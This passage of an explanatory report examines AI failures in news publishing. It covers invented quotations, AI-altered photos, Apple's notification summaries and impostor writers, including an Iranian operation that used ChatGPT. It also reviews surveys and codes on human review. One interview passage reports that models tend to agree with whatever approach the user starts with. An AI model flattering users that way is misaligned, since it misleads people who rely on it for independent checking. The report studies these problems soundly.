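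In the same month, Politiken, another Danish newspaper, published a fact box with false claims about an author's books and prizes. Its two accounts of the error don't quite match. The editor-in-chief, Amalie Kestler, said that someone had mistakenly used an open AI tool instead of the paper's own, which draws on its archive. But in its correction, Politiken linked the errors to tests of its new archive-based tools. Only the second account suggests that the archive tool may have failed, which matters to anyone thinking of buying a similar one. In both accounts, nobody checked the box properly, although the paper's procedures required it. Politiken corrected the errors and told staff that it was reviewing its AI guidelines.

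Chatbot text left in published work can be evidence that nobody reviewed it. In May 2026 the Telegraph ran a paragraph offering two additional subheadings for the article it appeared in. A Facebook post by Bristol Live ended with an offer to write alternative headlines. An article on the site Space Daily began, "Now I have all the verified sources I need." These leftovers are harmless in themselves, but an editor who misses a paragraph like that would probably miss a wrong date too. Someone may also have pasted the text in after the last check. After Marie Claire Australia left in a chatbot's comment on its own wording, the publisher said that the reporter had followed its AI policy.

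A byline can also wrongly suggest that the named reporter checked an article. Cleveland.com published an article under the name of Kaitlin Durbin, a Cleveland reporter, while she was on her honeymoon. She had neither written nor reviewed it. The site said it had added her name in error, and it changed the byline to its "Express Desk". That desk uses AI tools and, according to the site, has staff review the results.

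### Output that goes straight to readers

Some AI text reaches readers without the original publisher being able to review it. In December 2024 the BBC complained about Apple's iPhone software, which was condensing several news notifications into one line. One such line carried the BBC's name and a false claim that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. BBC editors could not have stopped this, because the software wrote the line after the BBC had sent its notifications.

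Apple suspended its AI summaries for news apps in January 2025. It brought them back that September in iOS 26 as an option, with a warning that a summary may change a headline's meaning. Readers can at least learn from the warning that the BBC did not write the summary, but not which summaries are wrong. Experiments with similar standing warnings give little reason to think that this one makes people check.

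Google has used AI to write headlines for articles in Discover, its feed of recommended articles. The AI gave a story about exploits in a video game the headline "BG3 players exploit children", according to a list of AI failures by Indicator, a publication on digital deception. As with Apple's summaries, the publisher's reputation suffers for words the publisher had no chance to edit.

Publishers have also caused such failures themselves. In 2025 the Belgian broadcaster VRT found that Ventures Media, which publishes Elle and Marie Claire in Belgium, had run articles under the names of journalists who did not exist. One of them, "Claire De Wilde", was credited with just under half of that year's articles on Marie Claire's Belgian site. An executive told VRT that the articles were a test and had received no editorial review. The publisher replaced the invented names with the magazines' names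 and added a notice stating that the editorial team had reviewed and edited the articles. The team may have done so after publication, but readers could not tell from the notice that the articles had first been published without review.

### Pictures that changed too much

An AI image tool may alter more than an editor asks it to. In May 2025 the Norwegian local newspaper Smaalenenes Avis had a photo of two politicians at a dinner, heavily tinted red by the lighting. After an AI tool was used to correct the colour, the politicians' faces and details in the background appeared different. Ordinary colour correction changes the colour of each pixel and leaves every shape where it was, but a generative tool can redraw the whole picture to resemble the original, so any part of it can change.

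An editor who checked only that the red was gone would have approved the result. The paper removed the image, and its editor, Anne Sterri Harestad, said the paper should not have AI pictures at all. A narrower remedy would be to compare the original and edited versions before publication. Software can do most of this by highlighting every place where an outline has moved.

Editors cannot compare a picture with the original when only the altered version is available. In May 2026 the Sun, the Telegraph, the Daily Mail and several other outlets published a picture of Thai policemen who had supposedly dressed in drag to catch a drug dealer. Someone had used AI to add the costumes. The newspapers had taken the picture from a police station's Facebook page, which would normally count as a good source. The station later posted what it described as the real picture. The newspapers were all relying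 on the same post, though a reader who saw the story in so many of them could easily have thought it was well confirmed.

Reuters withdrew a video of a Chinese paraglider caught in a storm after outside analysts found strong signs that AI had generated several seconds of it. Confirming that the flight had taken place would not have revealed this, because footage of a real event can be partly fake.

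### Editors deceived by outsiders

Outsiders plant content to mislead AI systems. They also use AI to mislead editors, and in those cases the check they have to get past is human review.

In 2025 Wired, Business Insider and several other outlets withdrew articles by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard. Press Gazette could not verify the details of people named in most of her articles. Wired became suspicious after publication, when she made an unusual request for payment. It admitted that her story had received neither the full fact-check nor the senior editor's review that first-time contributors should generally get. Business Insider widened its search, removed 38 essays in total over doubts about their authors or accuracy, and said it had strengthened its checks on contributors.

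An invoice also exposed the author of a column in the Mississippi Free Press in April 2026. Kevin Edwards, the section's editor, had noticed nothing odd about the text, but the name on the invoice did not match the byline. He then found that the author's social media links were dead and that the portrait was AI-generated. He withdrew three other planned columns because they showed similar signs.

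Checking sources can expose fabricated reporting before the writer sends an invoice. Nicholas Hune-Brown of The Local, a Toronto magazine, commissioned an article from the writer Victoria Goldiee and then began to doubt her. A doctor she claimed to have interviewed denied ever speaking to her. He contacted people quoted in her earlier articles and got similar answers. The Guardian and three other publications took her work down.

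#### A borrowed name

Neither of these checks would necessarily have exposed the person who wrote for Science under the name Caroline Williams. The real Caroline Williams is an established British science journalist, so an editor who looked up her name would have found a good record. The impostor had also been in touch with real sources by email, and they might well have confirmed the contact. After discovering the deception, the magazine reported no specific errors in the story, but two of the quotations had already appeared in articles by other writers.

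The real Williams later saw the original draft and called it "dry, clunky and badly written". Science's editors made it publishable through several rounds of editing, which revealed nothing about its author. John Travis, the managing news editor, said his team had dealt with the impostor only by email. He now thinks editors need to speak to writers by phone and video, but admits this is "probably not a perfect system either". The simplest check would have been to contact the real Williams at an address that did not come from the pitch.

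#### One editor's trust becomes the next editor's evidence

A writer called Daniel Robson appeared in Canadian outlets more than two dozen times before anyone established that he was probably not a real person. He claimed to specialize in terrorism and crime, and many of his articles defended the Moroccan state. The Ottawa Citizen published three of his opinion pieces in 2025. It did not pay for them, so no invoice could raise suspicion, and its staff found him prompt and polite. When the paper eventually asked to verify his identity, he cited emergency dental surgery and a trip to France, then broke off contact.

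The magazine Policy Options (2026) removed its own article by Robson after failing to resolve doubts about his identity. Les Perreaux, the editor-in-chief, said he had accepted the piece partly because other Canadian publications had already printed Robson's byline. He called this "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential". Nearly a month of cooperative editing had reassured him further.

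Checks by several editors give much less protection when the editors trust one another's decisions. Suppose five editors each have an even chance of spotting a fake author. If each checks independently, the chance that all five miss him is about 3%. If only the first checks and the others trust her decision, the chance is 50%, and by the fifth acceptance he has an impressive list of publications.

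The Citizen now considers opinion pieces from new writers only if they live in Ottawa or spend time there often, and agree to meet a journalist and pose for a photo. These rules should keep out most invented authors. They will also exclude honest writers from elsewhere, which is a smaller problem for a city newspaper than for an international magazine.

#### Experts who may not exist

Companies also invent experts for journalists to quote, because links from reputable news sites help the companies rank higher in Google's search results. They reply to journalists' requests in these experts' names through services such as Qwoted, often very quickly. Outlets including Forbes, Vice and Glamour had quoted Dr Eleni Nicolaou, a supposed art therapist, more than 30 times before Qwoted removed her profile because her details were false.

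Waugh (2026), in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*, reports that top finance publications had quoted an expert called James Allen dozens of times. He failed Qwoted's verification process and did not reply to repeated requests to prove that he exists. Qwoted has banned hundreds of agencies, executives and experts, including some real people who use AI to write their answers or comment on subjects they know little about. Reporters should be able to catch most of the invented experts by phoning their employer or professional body, but reporters on deadline are tempted by ready-made quotations because using them saves a phone call.

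#### The Iranian operation

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts from Iran whose users had placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets since July 2025, under seven invented names. The users had ChatGPT revise articles in English about the conflict between the United States and Iran and write cover letters to editors, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm hired to spread influence, but could not identify the firm.

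*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes one of the invented authors, Ervin B. Hoskins, whose articles also appeared in Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor. His column reached the Port St. Joe Star, a Florida weekly, through PeaceVoice, a small think tank that regularly sends the paper opinion pieces. David Adlerstein, the publisher, did not check who Hoskins was because he already had a relationship with PeaceVoice. He told the Washington Post that he usually leaves out its columns because his area is conservative, but that he had found this one thought-provoking. He therefore did review the article's quality, but he also needed to check the author's identity.

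Daily Kos had no such review, because Hoskins posted on its community platform, where staff do not read articles before publication. The operation therefore got articles published both with and without editorial review. All three outlets have since removed his work, but the same column was apparently still online at another Florida paper in mid-October.

The operation produced fewer than seven articles a month, and nobody seems to know how many people read them. OpenAI said that AI gave the operators greater scale, efficiency, fluency and editorial ability, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI*. With so few articles, the fluent English and the editing probably helped more than the scale. OpenAI can see only what people do on its own service, so its report would not include similar operations that used other companies' models. One of the seven names, Michael Harrison, had already come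 to light in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. An editor who received a Harrison article after that might have found the connection by searching for the name, though it is a common one.

An AI-text detector would not have settled any of these cases. It can offer evidence about how someone wrote a text, but an editor worried about a false identity needs to know who sent it. In August 2026 the detector Pangram classed a Wall Street Journal column by the hedge fund billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI, though not for the whole text, and the Journal defended the column as his genuine opinion.

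### What the known cases leave out

In many of these cases, someone outside the newsroom noticed the problem first.

| Outlet | Who raised the alarm | Time from publication until the outlet acted |
|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | The man it had misquoted | 2 days |
| New York Times (Poilievre) | A reader | 17 days |
| Science | The journalist whose name the impostor used | about 3 months |
| Ottawa Citizen | Another news outlet that Robson had approached | at least 8 months |
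| Outlets in the Iranian operation | OpenAI | up to 15 months |

The reader, who gave her name as Iris, had looked up Poilievre's speeches from March and could not find the quotation. She asked the bureau chief about it on the social network Bluesky the day after publication. The New York Times explained the long delay by saying that its reporter did not use Bluesky regularly.

Iris could do this because a party leader's speeches are public. If software invented a quotation about a swimming pool from a council's finance director, perhaps only the director and a few people at the meeting could tell, and the director might not bother to complain. The known cases are therefore skewed towards famous people, large outlets and claims that a stranger can check.

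Published failures also don't show how often AI fails. A single Norwegian newsroom uses AI on more than 200 stories a day, or over 70,000 a year, while Press Gazette's list has only 30-odd entries since 2023. The list is obviously incomplete, because a failure is added only after somebody has noticed it and made it public.

The share of affected articles is known in two of the cases. Vandermeersch had false quotations in 28% of his pieces. In January 2023, after someone pointed out errors in one article, the technology site CNET audited all 77 financial explainers it had written with an AI tool and corrected 41 of them (53%). Editors had expanded and edited the drafts before publication but missed these errors. CNET said that only a small number needed substantial correction, and that the others had minor faults such as transposed numbers or incomplete company names. The tool is older than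 any current model. Both figures come from work that somebody already had reason to suspect, so neither is a typical rate.

Successful checks rarely become news, which makes it impossible to calculate what share of faults reviewers catch. Most editors who reject a suspicious pitch presumably just delete the email. In one case that did become news, the Toronto magazine The Grind delayed an issue in 2025 because its editors suspected that AI had written seven of the articles they had commissioned. When the editors challenged the writers, some supplied fake phone numbers for the people they had supposedly interviewed.

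Some entries in the list involve no known falsehood. The Australian site Crikey prohibits AI, so it removed four articles by a contributor who said she had used ChatGPT to proofread and suggest better phrasing. The Financial Times added a note to a Harvard professor's column after learning that he had used AI to shorten it. Readers may reasonably care about these breaches of a publication's rules, but they are not evidence that AI output is unreliable.

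Many of the real errors also involved broken rules. Berlingske and Politiken both required a human check that did not take place, and King Features had banned AI altogether. These cases are arguably evidence against unchecked use more than against the tools themselves. For example, an AI search that leads a reporter to the right speech is useful if she then listens to it.

This defence is weaker if a newsroom treats the rule as the safeguard. Edwards's job was to cover AI, and Vandermeersch's included exploring its responsible use in newsrooms. Both knew that models invent things. A newsroom should expect some of its staff to be tired, ill or in a hurry on any given day, and a tool that blocks quotations it cannot match to a source would still work then.

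### Fabrication before AI

People invented quotations long before language models did. Cyca recalls Stephen Glass, who made up stories at The New Republic in the 1990s, and Jayson Blair, who left the New York Times in 2003 after inventing details in his reporting. Their editors took a long time to stop them. Reporters also make honest mistakes. Cyca says an article she edited repeated a wrong figure from an official press release.

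The fair comparison is therefore with reporters who work without AI, but no newsroom seems to have published rates of false quotations for both.

AI changes who can cause a fabrication. Glass and Blair had to choose to deceive their readers, which most journalists would never do, out of honesty or fear of losing their careers. The bureau chief in Canada and Edwards at Ars Technica were looking for somebody's real words. With AI, an honest reporter can publish a false quotation by skipping a check, and far more reporters skip checks than set out to deceive.

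For outsiders, AI mainly reduces the work needed to deceive a publication. The impostor at Science used methods that would have worked twenty years ago: a real journalist's name, an email account and quotations from other people's articles. But writing a plausible draft used to take some knowledge and several days. With AI it takes much less of both, so an impostor can send out many pitches and needs only one tired editor to accept. At least six publications received messages from the false Williams within a few months.

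Cyca argues that outlets should treat AI fabrication as seriously as they treated Blair's, and she objects to freelancers losing work over it when a bureau chief apparently does not. Equal treatment seems right. Severe penalties may make people check more carefully, but they also give anyone who discovers their own mistake a reason to hide it. Vandermeersch realised in late 2025 that two of his articles contained AI-generated quotations. He did not correct them, and the rest came out only when another journalist investigated.

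## What journalists and managers say about the risk

Hardly anyone who works in the media says that AI-based systems carry no risk. Surveys have seldom included that exact statement, but a few gave journalists a way to deny the risk, and almost none did.

Romanian television journalists came closest to answering the question directly. In autumn 2024, Vlăduțescu and Stănescu (2025), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Romanian Broadcasting*, asked 128 of them whether AI "can contribute to the spread of false information if not used correctly". About 84% strongly agreed, one person disagreed, and nobody strongly disagreed. The condition "if not used correctly" makes the statement easy to accept, since almost any tool can do harm when misused. Another statement, that using AI to generate news involves risks to journalism ethics, had no such condition, and 81% agreed with it while seven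 people, about 5%, disagreed.

*Journalists' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Disinformation Risks* (Peña-Alonso, Peña-Fernández and Meso-Ayerdi, 2025) reports a survey of 504 journalists in the Basque Country, conducted in May and June 2024. Five of them thought AI would not increase the risk of disinformation at all. The journalists could also choose up to two risks of using AI from a list. The published counts imply that three people answered "none other" for both choices, so fewer than 1% seem to have named no risk.

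### What executives claim

The American newspaper chain McClatchy comes closest to denying the risk outright. Its "Content Scaling Agent" rewrites reporters' stories for different audiences, and CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that McClatchy's journalists are told the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". In April 2026 one of the chain's papers, the Sacramento Bee, used it for an article on allegations of sexual assault against a congressman, and one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. The reporters whose work the article drew on had reviewed it and missed the mistake.

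The paper removed the sentence without publishing a correction. Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive vice president of local news, said its journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor had later found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses a statement came from. The tool may well have invented nothing, since it could have attributed one witness's account to another using only material in the source. A promise not to invent facts therefore offers little protection against this kind of error. McClatchy's policy requires reporters to review the output, which implies that the company thinks the tool can fail.

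Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of the German publisher Axel Springer, is a strong supporter of AI. *Axel Springer's A.I. Edict* (Darcy, 2025) reports that in July 2025 he told employees worldwide that they must all use it. "You only have to explain if you didn't use AI," he said, according to MediaPost's *Axel Springer Tells Staff They Only Have To Explain*. In June 2026 the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung deleted an AI-written opinion piece by the premier of Thuringia, and MediaPost's *Two Top German Newspapers Publish AI-Written Articles* (2026) reports that Döpfner criticised the deletion. DW adds that he has no problem with publishing AI-created texts under his own byline. But putting your name to a text means accepting responsibility for it, which you can do even if you know it might be wrong.

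Other heavy users of AI say they keep people in charge. Chris Quinn, editor of Cleveland.com and the Plain Dealer, hired an "AI rewrite specialist" to turn reporters' material into articles with a chatbot and then fact-check them, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). "Humans — not AI — control every step," he says in an article quoted by the Church Times. That describes the intended procedure, but Cleveland.com has published an article under the name of a reporter who had never seen it.

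Inception Point AI makes more podcast episodes than its staff can listen to. Its chief executive, Jeanine Wright, says in TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week* that people still review "hard politics or hard news" before release. When the company's software detected that the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk was trending, staff listened to the episodes about it before releasing them.

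Politico's Report Builder, which lets paying subscribers generate policy reports from the site's archive, has produced false statements. According to MediaPost, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz argued at an arbitration hearing that the tool sits "outside the newsroom", so its output does not have to meet the standard for articles. That argument may settle which rules apply, but subscribers could still brief clients on the basis of false statements.

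### The case for accepting the risk

One argument for publishing without review is that some work carries so little risk that checking it wastes an editor's time. This is more reasonable than arguing that the software never fails, which none of these people does.

Software seldom makes a serious mistake in a narrow task, such as filling a template with company results or shortening a reporter's finished story. Reporters make mistakes too, and nobody sees that as a reason to stop publishing their work. Models keep improving, so an editor who gave up on AI in 2024 may be judging it by tools that have since been replaced. Readers can also get much of the news anywhere, such as sports results, weather and road closures. A small error in this kind of news does little harm, and somebody will probably point it out.

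The time saved by skipping checks can be worth a lot to a small newsroom. Suppose a local paper with two journalists publishes 20 automated items a day and spends two minutes checking each one. That takes 40 minutes a day, or three hours and 20 minutes in a five-day week, which is enough time to attend a council meeting and write it up. If checking catches one wrong kick-off time a month, the council report would serve readers better. The argument seems right for items like these.

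The argument that commodity news is low-risk becomes weaker as the category grows. The publisher Mediahuis is testing AI agents that choose, write and check what it calls "first-line" news, so that its 2,000 journalists can focus on interviews and investigations. Tobitt's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out 'first-line' news reporting* lists possible sources including news agencies, the Flemish parliament, Oxfam, and the social media posts of Belgium's prime minister and a party leader. A party leader's post is easy to report, but it is also a claim that somebody may dispute, so it would matter if the story left out who made it. Mediahuis seems to accept that such news carries risk, because a person reviews every story before publication.

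The argument also assumes that journalists will spend the saved time on better reporting. The Reuters Institute's British survey offers little evidence of this. Frequent AI users were more likely than others to say they spent too much time on low-level tasks, and those who never used AI were the most satisfied with their time for complex and creative work. Perhaps journalists turn to AI because they are already overloaded. But managers may also respond to the time saved by cutting staff. In the worldwide Future Newsrooms Study, 43% expected advances in AI to lead to job cuts within three years, according to *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* (Mayhew, 2026).

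A columnist for Fast Company (2025) makes the case without relying on that assumption. He thinks it more likely that the reporter "no longer exists" and that an editor or sole proprietor publishes as many useful pieces as possible. He asks why it should matter whether a machine wrote the copy if it informs people and they read it. This is a fair question for a town that would otherwise have no news. But he requires that a person check the quality, and he warns that AI mistakes can damage a publication's integrity "like nothing else". His argument therefore supports AI writing only with human review.

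### What the surveys asked

Most journalists in recent surveys expect AI to make false information more common or journalism less accurate. Besides the Romanian and Basque studies, the main evidence comes from the Reuters Institute's British survey, the University of Zurich's *Clear Majority of Swiss Media Professionals Use AI Tools*, and Medianet's *Journalists embrace AI despite rising concerns and threat to jobs, report reveals*, which covers Australia.

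| Survey | Who answered, and when | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peña-Alonso and colleagues | 504 Basque journalists, May–June 2024 | How far AI will increase the risk of disinformation | 90% "considerably" or "significantly" |
| Reuters Institute | 1,004 UK journalists, August–November 2024 | AI's possible negative effect on accuracy | 57% "extremely concerned" |
| Vlăduțescu and Stănescu | 128 Romanian TV journalists, September–November 2024 | Whether AI can help spread false information if used incorrectly | 96% agree |
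| University of Zurich | 730 Swiss media professionals, 2025 | Whether AI in Swiss journalism encourages misinformation | 61% think so |
| Medianet | 803 Australian journalists, January 2026 | AI's effect on the integrity or quality of journalism | 93% concerned |

The gap between the British and Australian figures is smaller than it looks, because the British figure counts only people who chose the strongest answer, while the Australian one counts everyone who expressed concern. The Basque question covers fakes made by outsiders as well as errors made in newsrooms. Respondents seem to have had outsiders in mind, since 76% named the difficulty of spotting fakes as a main risk and 67% named getting inaccurate content or data. The Swiss question is the most relevant to full reliance because it concerns journalism's own use of AI. A clear majority (61%) agreed, but a much smaller one than in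 the Basque survey.

A 2024 survey of 95 television professionals in Jordan found roughly neutral attitudes to AI. The average was 3.15 on a five-point scale, slightly above the midpoint of 3. If the true average were exactly 3, chance would produce a result at least this far from it about one time in nine. Khaireddin and Alrababah (2026), who report the survey in *Attitudes of Media Professionals Working in Jordanian Satellite Channels*, call the attitudes negative because they compare the average with 3.5. Their study is therefore weaker evidence of negative attitudes than its summary suggests.

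The Jordanian paper also misinterprets its significance tests. It reports a difference between men and women although its test gives no evidence of one (*p* = 0.392), and it dismisses differences by age, experience and job that did pass its own threshold. It gives averages for blocks of ten questions rather than the answers to each, and mentions no statement that AI is free of risk. The respondents objected that AI would reduce their creativity, threaten their careers, fail to respect privacy and increase media crime, and only part of this concerns whether the output is correct.

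Two broader surveys support the Swiss survey's findings, but less directly. *What It Means to Do Journalism in the Age of AI* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mitchell and colleagues) reports a late 2024 survey of more than 430 journalists from over 60 countries. Two-thirds said technology in general had a positive effect on their work, but only a third said AI had a positive effect on the information landscape. *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of nearly 1,900 journalists by the public relations firm Cision. Half named accuracy, fact-checking and combating misinformation as the profession's top challenge, though that answer includes misinformation unrelated to AI.

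Managers are more hopeful, as they were in Norway before the 2025 election. In the British survey, 34% of the most senior journalists saw AI as a large opportunity, compared with 15% of the whole sample, but 53% of the senior group also saw it as a large threat. In the worldwide survey that Mayhew describes, 52% called "cultural resistance or scepticism" a barrier to wider use of AI. The answers don't show whether the scepticism was justified.

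These percentages measure what people think about the risk, not how often the software makes mistakes. Staff who aren't worried may not have noticed its errors. Some of the worry is about jobs. Around 64% of the Romanian journalists thought AI could affect employment in television, and 22% of the Australians had lost work to it or knew someone who had. Self-interest could bias the answers in either direction, because reporters may fear for their jobs and managers may want to justify software they bought.

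Surveys are more useful when they ask people about their own experience. In Switzerland, 15% of the journalists surveyed said that AI had led to errors in their newsroom. This can't be turned into a rate either, since several people may have reported the same error and nobody could report one that went unnoticed. 18% said they lacked the time to check AI-generated information carefully, and 24% said they lacked the time to add sources of their own. Most said that their newsroom had no systematic quality checks for AI, or that they knew of none. Journalists are well placed to know about this lack of time and checks, which would tend to lower *c*, the share of errors that a reviewer catches.

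### Why journalists want a check

For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Germany, China and Malaysia about two kinds of personalisation: rewriting a story for different readers, and journalists adapting AI tools to their own work. They recruited partly through their own contacts, and most interviewees had used such tools but could only speculate about personalised stories. The interviews explain the objections better than percentages do, but they can't show how many journalists share them.

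#### The blame stays with a person

A journalist at a German public broadcaster described a woman who had to leave her post after an AI-generated image appeared in a news report. The journalist felt sorry for her, because she had been busy and stressed, but thought the outcome was right, saying "we own our stories". A former editor-in-chief of BusinessWeek makes a similar point in the Columbia Journalism Review: "A human source can be held accountable; a chatbot cannot." ChatGPT suggested that sentence to him.

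Journalists can be responsible for a story without having the means to check it. A junior journalist at a Chinese state-affiliated outlet said, "With my pay and resources I can only verify so far." The journalist could show that each sentence had a source, but not that it was true. An editor in a management role at a German public broadcaster placed the responsibility on management instead, because no organisation can hire 15,000 people to double-check AI texts. She made an exception for staff who had been negligent or had skipped the approval procedure.

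Yu and colleagues compare this with a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a position in which a person takes the blame for a system she barely controls. The Reuters Institute's *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?* describes an imagined newsroom where AI agents cover company results and the journalists are mainly "liability bearers". These accounts explain why a reporter and her publisher might disagree about the same error rate, since the publisher gets the savings and the reporter may lose her job. They are not evidence that the software is often wrong.

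#### Wrong answers that look like confirmation

Several interviewees had received AI results that seemed better than they were. One traced an apparently useful source to "a very obscure outlet merely reposting someone else's material". Another asked for information on a subject she had covered before, and the AI returned only her own articles. A third noticed that models tend to agree with whatever approach the user starts with.

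In each case the answer would have matched what the journalist already believed, so her usual test of whether something looks odd would not have caught the problem. Neither would a search for invented facts, because the facts may have been real. She would have had to notice that two sources were the same, or that she was the second source herself.

#### What the software left out

Checking every sentence in a draft against its source does not show a reviewer what is missing. One of the Chinese journalists found that her AI tools could not find Arabic sources about a Middle Eastern foundation. They also had no access to public accounts on WeChat, where many Chinese companies publish announcements. She knew to look there herself. A colleague who received her finished research would have seen a list of good sources with no sign of the gap.

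Yu and colleagues illustrated the problem with a German investigation that anyone could read online. They asked three AI systems an open question that the investigation answered. Two failed to find the relevant figures and the third gave wrong ones, but all three answered correctly once they had the article's address. So a journalist can get a good answer from a source they already know of, but may never learn that other relevant sources exist. Yu and colleagues did not compare the systems with an ordinary search engine, which might have missed the article too.

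They also had language models rewrite 12 news articles for five kinds of reader, after picking out two to four facts in each article that a reader needs to understand it. The rewritten versions kept only about 75% of these facts, though none of the omissions changed an article's main idea. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised the share of facts kept by about five percentage points. If an article has three such facts and each has an independent 75% chance of being kept, only 42% of versions will keep all three, compared with 51% if the chance is 80%.

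Versions written for different readers also left out different facts. When Google's Gemini wrote one version for language learners and another for specialists, about a third of the essential facts that appeared in at least one version were missing from the other. Some loss is reasonable in a simplified text, and other people might have considered different facts essential. An AI model also did most of the scoring, though it agreed well with a manual review of 103 judgments. Still, an editor who approves the original article has not approved these versions, and one manager pointed out that journalists cannot read a thousand of them.

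Interviewees thought software could safely change a story's form, such as its length or tone, as long as its meaning stayed the same. One of them showed how hard it is to separate form from meaning. Saying that shopkeepers "opened their shops again" is neutral, but saying that they "could open" them again suggests that something had forced them to close. Both sentences may be accurate, so a fact-check would not catch the difference.

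#### Data and suppliers

A German public broadcaster built its own AI toolbox so that, as one of its journalists put it, "we don't send our data to the US". But another interviewee said her employer's approved AI tool, though very good, did not cover all her needs, so she sometimes used her own assistant at work despite the restrictions. If an organisation blocks outside tools without offering a good alternative, staff may therefore move confidential material to private accounts, where the organisation has even less control over it.

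Journalists in Britain worry less about accidentally exposing personal data than about anything else on the Reuters Institute's list. Only 25% were extremely concerned about it, compared with 60% for public trust and 57% for accuracy. Opinion seems a poor guide to risk here, because a newspaper can correct a wrong figure the next day but cannot take back the name of a source. Many journalists rarely handle such secrets, which may explain the low figure, but an average across the profession does not help the few who do.

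More people worry about dependence on suppliers. In Switzerland, 75% of respondents saw growing dependence on technology companies, and 46% wanted news organisations to develop AI tools together. In the British survey, 57% said their main outlet used only tools from other companies, and 9% said it used only its own. An outlet that still has editors can at least fall back on them when a supplier's tool gets worse or disappears.

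### Why heavier users worry less

Journalists who use AI more tend to see less danger in it. Among British journalists who used it daily, 48% called it a large threat and 45% a large opportunity, compared with 62% and 15% of the whole sample. Peña-Alonso and colleagues found the same tendency in the Basque Country, though the link was fairly weak. An obvious explanation is that experience corrects exaggerated fears. If so, publishers should give more weight to the views of the people who know the tools best.

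The British survey is only partly consistent with this. It tested knowledge of AI with six true-or-false questions, and people who scored higher were more concerned about its possible harms, though they were also more likely to see an opportunity in it. General knowledge of AI therefore can't explain why daily users are less concerned, but practical knowledge might. Somebody who corrects AI transcripts every day learns where they go wrong, and a quiz about AI would not measure that.

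Self-selection could produce the same pattern without anybody changing their mind, since people who distrust AI avoid it. The Australian figures give this some support. Between the 2024 survey and the one in January 2026, the share of journalists using generative AI rose from 37% to 54%, while the share concerned about its effect on journalism rose from 88% to 93%. If using AI did much to calm people, concern should have fallen, although job losses and published failures also increased over the same period and may have pushed it up.

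Only 7% of the Australians were unconcerned. Even if all of that 7% used AI, those figures would mean that at least 87% of AI users were concerned. Heavy users may worry less than their colleagues, but most of them are still concerned.

The least comfortable explanation is that users worry less because they have become complacent. A journalist who uses a tool every day sees it work most of the time, and the errors she misses add to her confidence. Research on automation makes this plausible, and in the experiment with a misleading chatbot the heaviest users often skipped reading the task. The surveys didn't measure how many errors respondents caught, so they can't distinguish well-informed users from complacent ones. A trial could do so by giving a tool to a random half of a group of volunteers and testing everyone with planted errors before and six months later. If the users' worry fell,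 catching more errors would mean they had learned something, while catching fewer would mean they had become complacent. If their worry didn't fall, self-selection would be the more likely reason for the pattern in the surveys.

The risk also depends on the kind of work. Journalists in Britain use AI most for transcription, translation and copy-editing, and using it to correct grammar is less risky than asking it for facts. Among the most senior journalists, 18% used AI daily, three times the share among those with limited editorial responsibility. Senior journalists set strategy and can decide to drop the human check, but they probably spend less time than their staff correcting AI drafts. A publisher that asks only its senior managers whether the check is still necessary can expect a more optimistic answer than the rest of the newsroom would give.

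## What codes, laws and rulings require of human editors

One common reason for having a person check AI output is that someone must be accountable for it, however rarely the software is wrong. Suppose a local paper publishes an AI-written report that falsely accuses the council's finance director of hiding the swimming pool's losses. She will want a correction, an apology and perhaps damages. The software can't answer for the story, because it has no money, job or reputation to lose. A person must therefore answer for it, and since it is unfair to blame someone who couldn't have prevented the mistake, that person must be able to stop the story before publication.

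Sorrentino and colleagues support the first half of this argument, writing that accountability requires identifiable agents. The second half is weaker, because the argument shows that somebody must control the system but not that somebody must read every story. A dairy is responsible for all the milk it sells, although nobody tastes every bottle. Similarly, the publisher of Redazione Zero accepts responsibility for articles he has not approved, and he keeps some control because he can switch the software off.

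A dairy can test a sample of its bottles because they are nearly identical, but one accurate article is weak evidence that the next will be accurate. Damages also can't fully repair a false accusation that thousands of people have read. These are good reasons for an editor to read any report that accuses a named person, but poor reasons to read tomorrow's temperatures. Most newsroom codes don't distinguish between these kinds of report.

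### Codes that require a check

Written rules on AI are common but not universal, according to CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, which reviewed 30 research articles. In *Policies in Parallel?*, Becker, Simon and Crum compared the guidelines of 52 news organisations and found broad agreement on human supervision. But supervision can mean much less than reading every item, so the finding doesn't show how many outlets require an editor to check each AI text.

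The Associated Press has expanded the permitted uses of AI while still requiring human review. In August 2023 AP told staff to treat generative AI output as "unvetted source material" and not to use ChatGPT for publishable content. It later allowed experiments with Spanish translations, summaries and headlines, all of which a journalist vets before publication, according to Barrett's *Updates to generative AI standards*. Since July 2026 AP has also permitted AI for early research and transcription, and a journalist must review all AI output, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026).

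Under the rule that treats AI output as "unvetted source material", a reporter should confirm a quotation from a chatbot before printing it, as she would an anonymous tip.

The BBC's 2025 editorial guidelines require human oversight and editorial approval for any product that uses AI, according to the trade magazine Broadcast. It is unclear whether an editor must approve every summary or could approve a summarising tool once and then check its output occasionally. OPB, a public broadcaster in Oregon, more explicitly requires its journalists and editors to review, verify and approve all AI-assisted material before publication.

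The BBC executive Rhodri Talfan Davies defended human oversight by citing the risk of error, according to IBC. Better software would weaken that reason but not the argument from responsibility. A newsroom that relies only on the risk of error should be ready to say at what error rate it would drop human oversight.

### Codes that keep AI from writing

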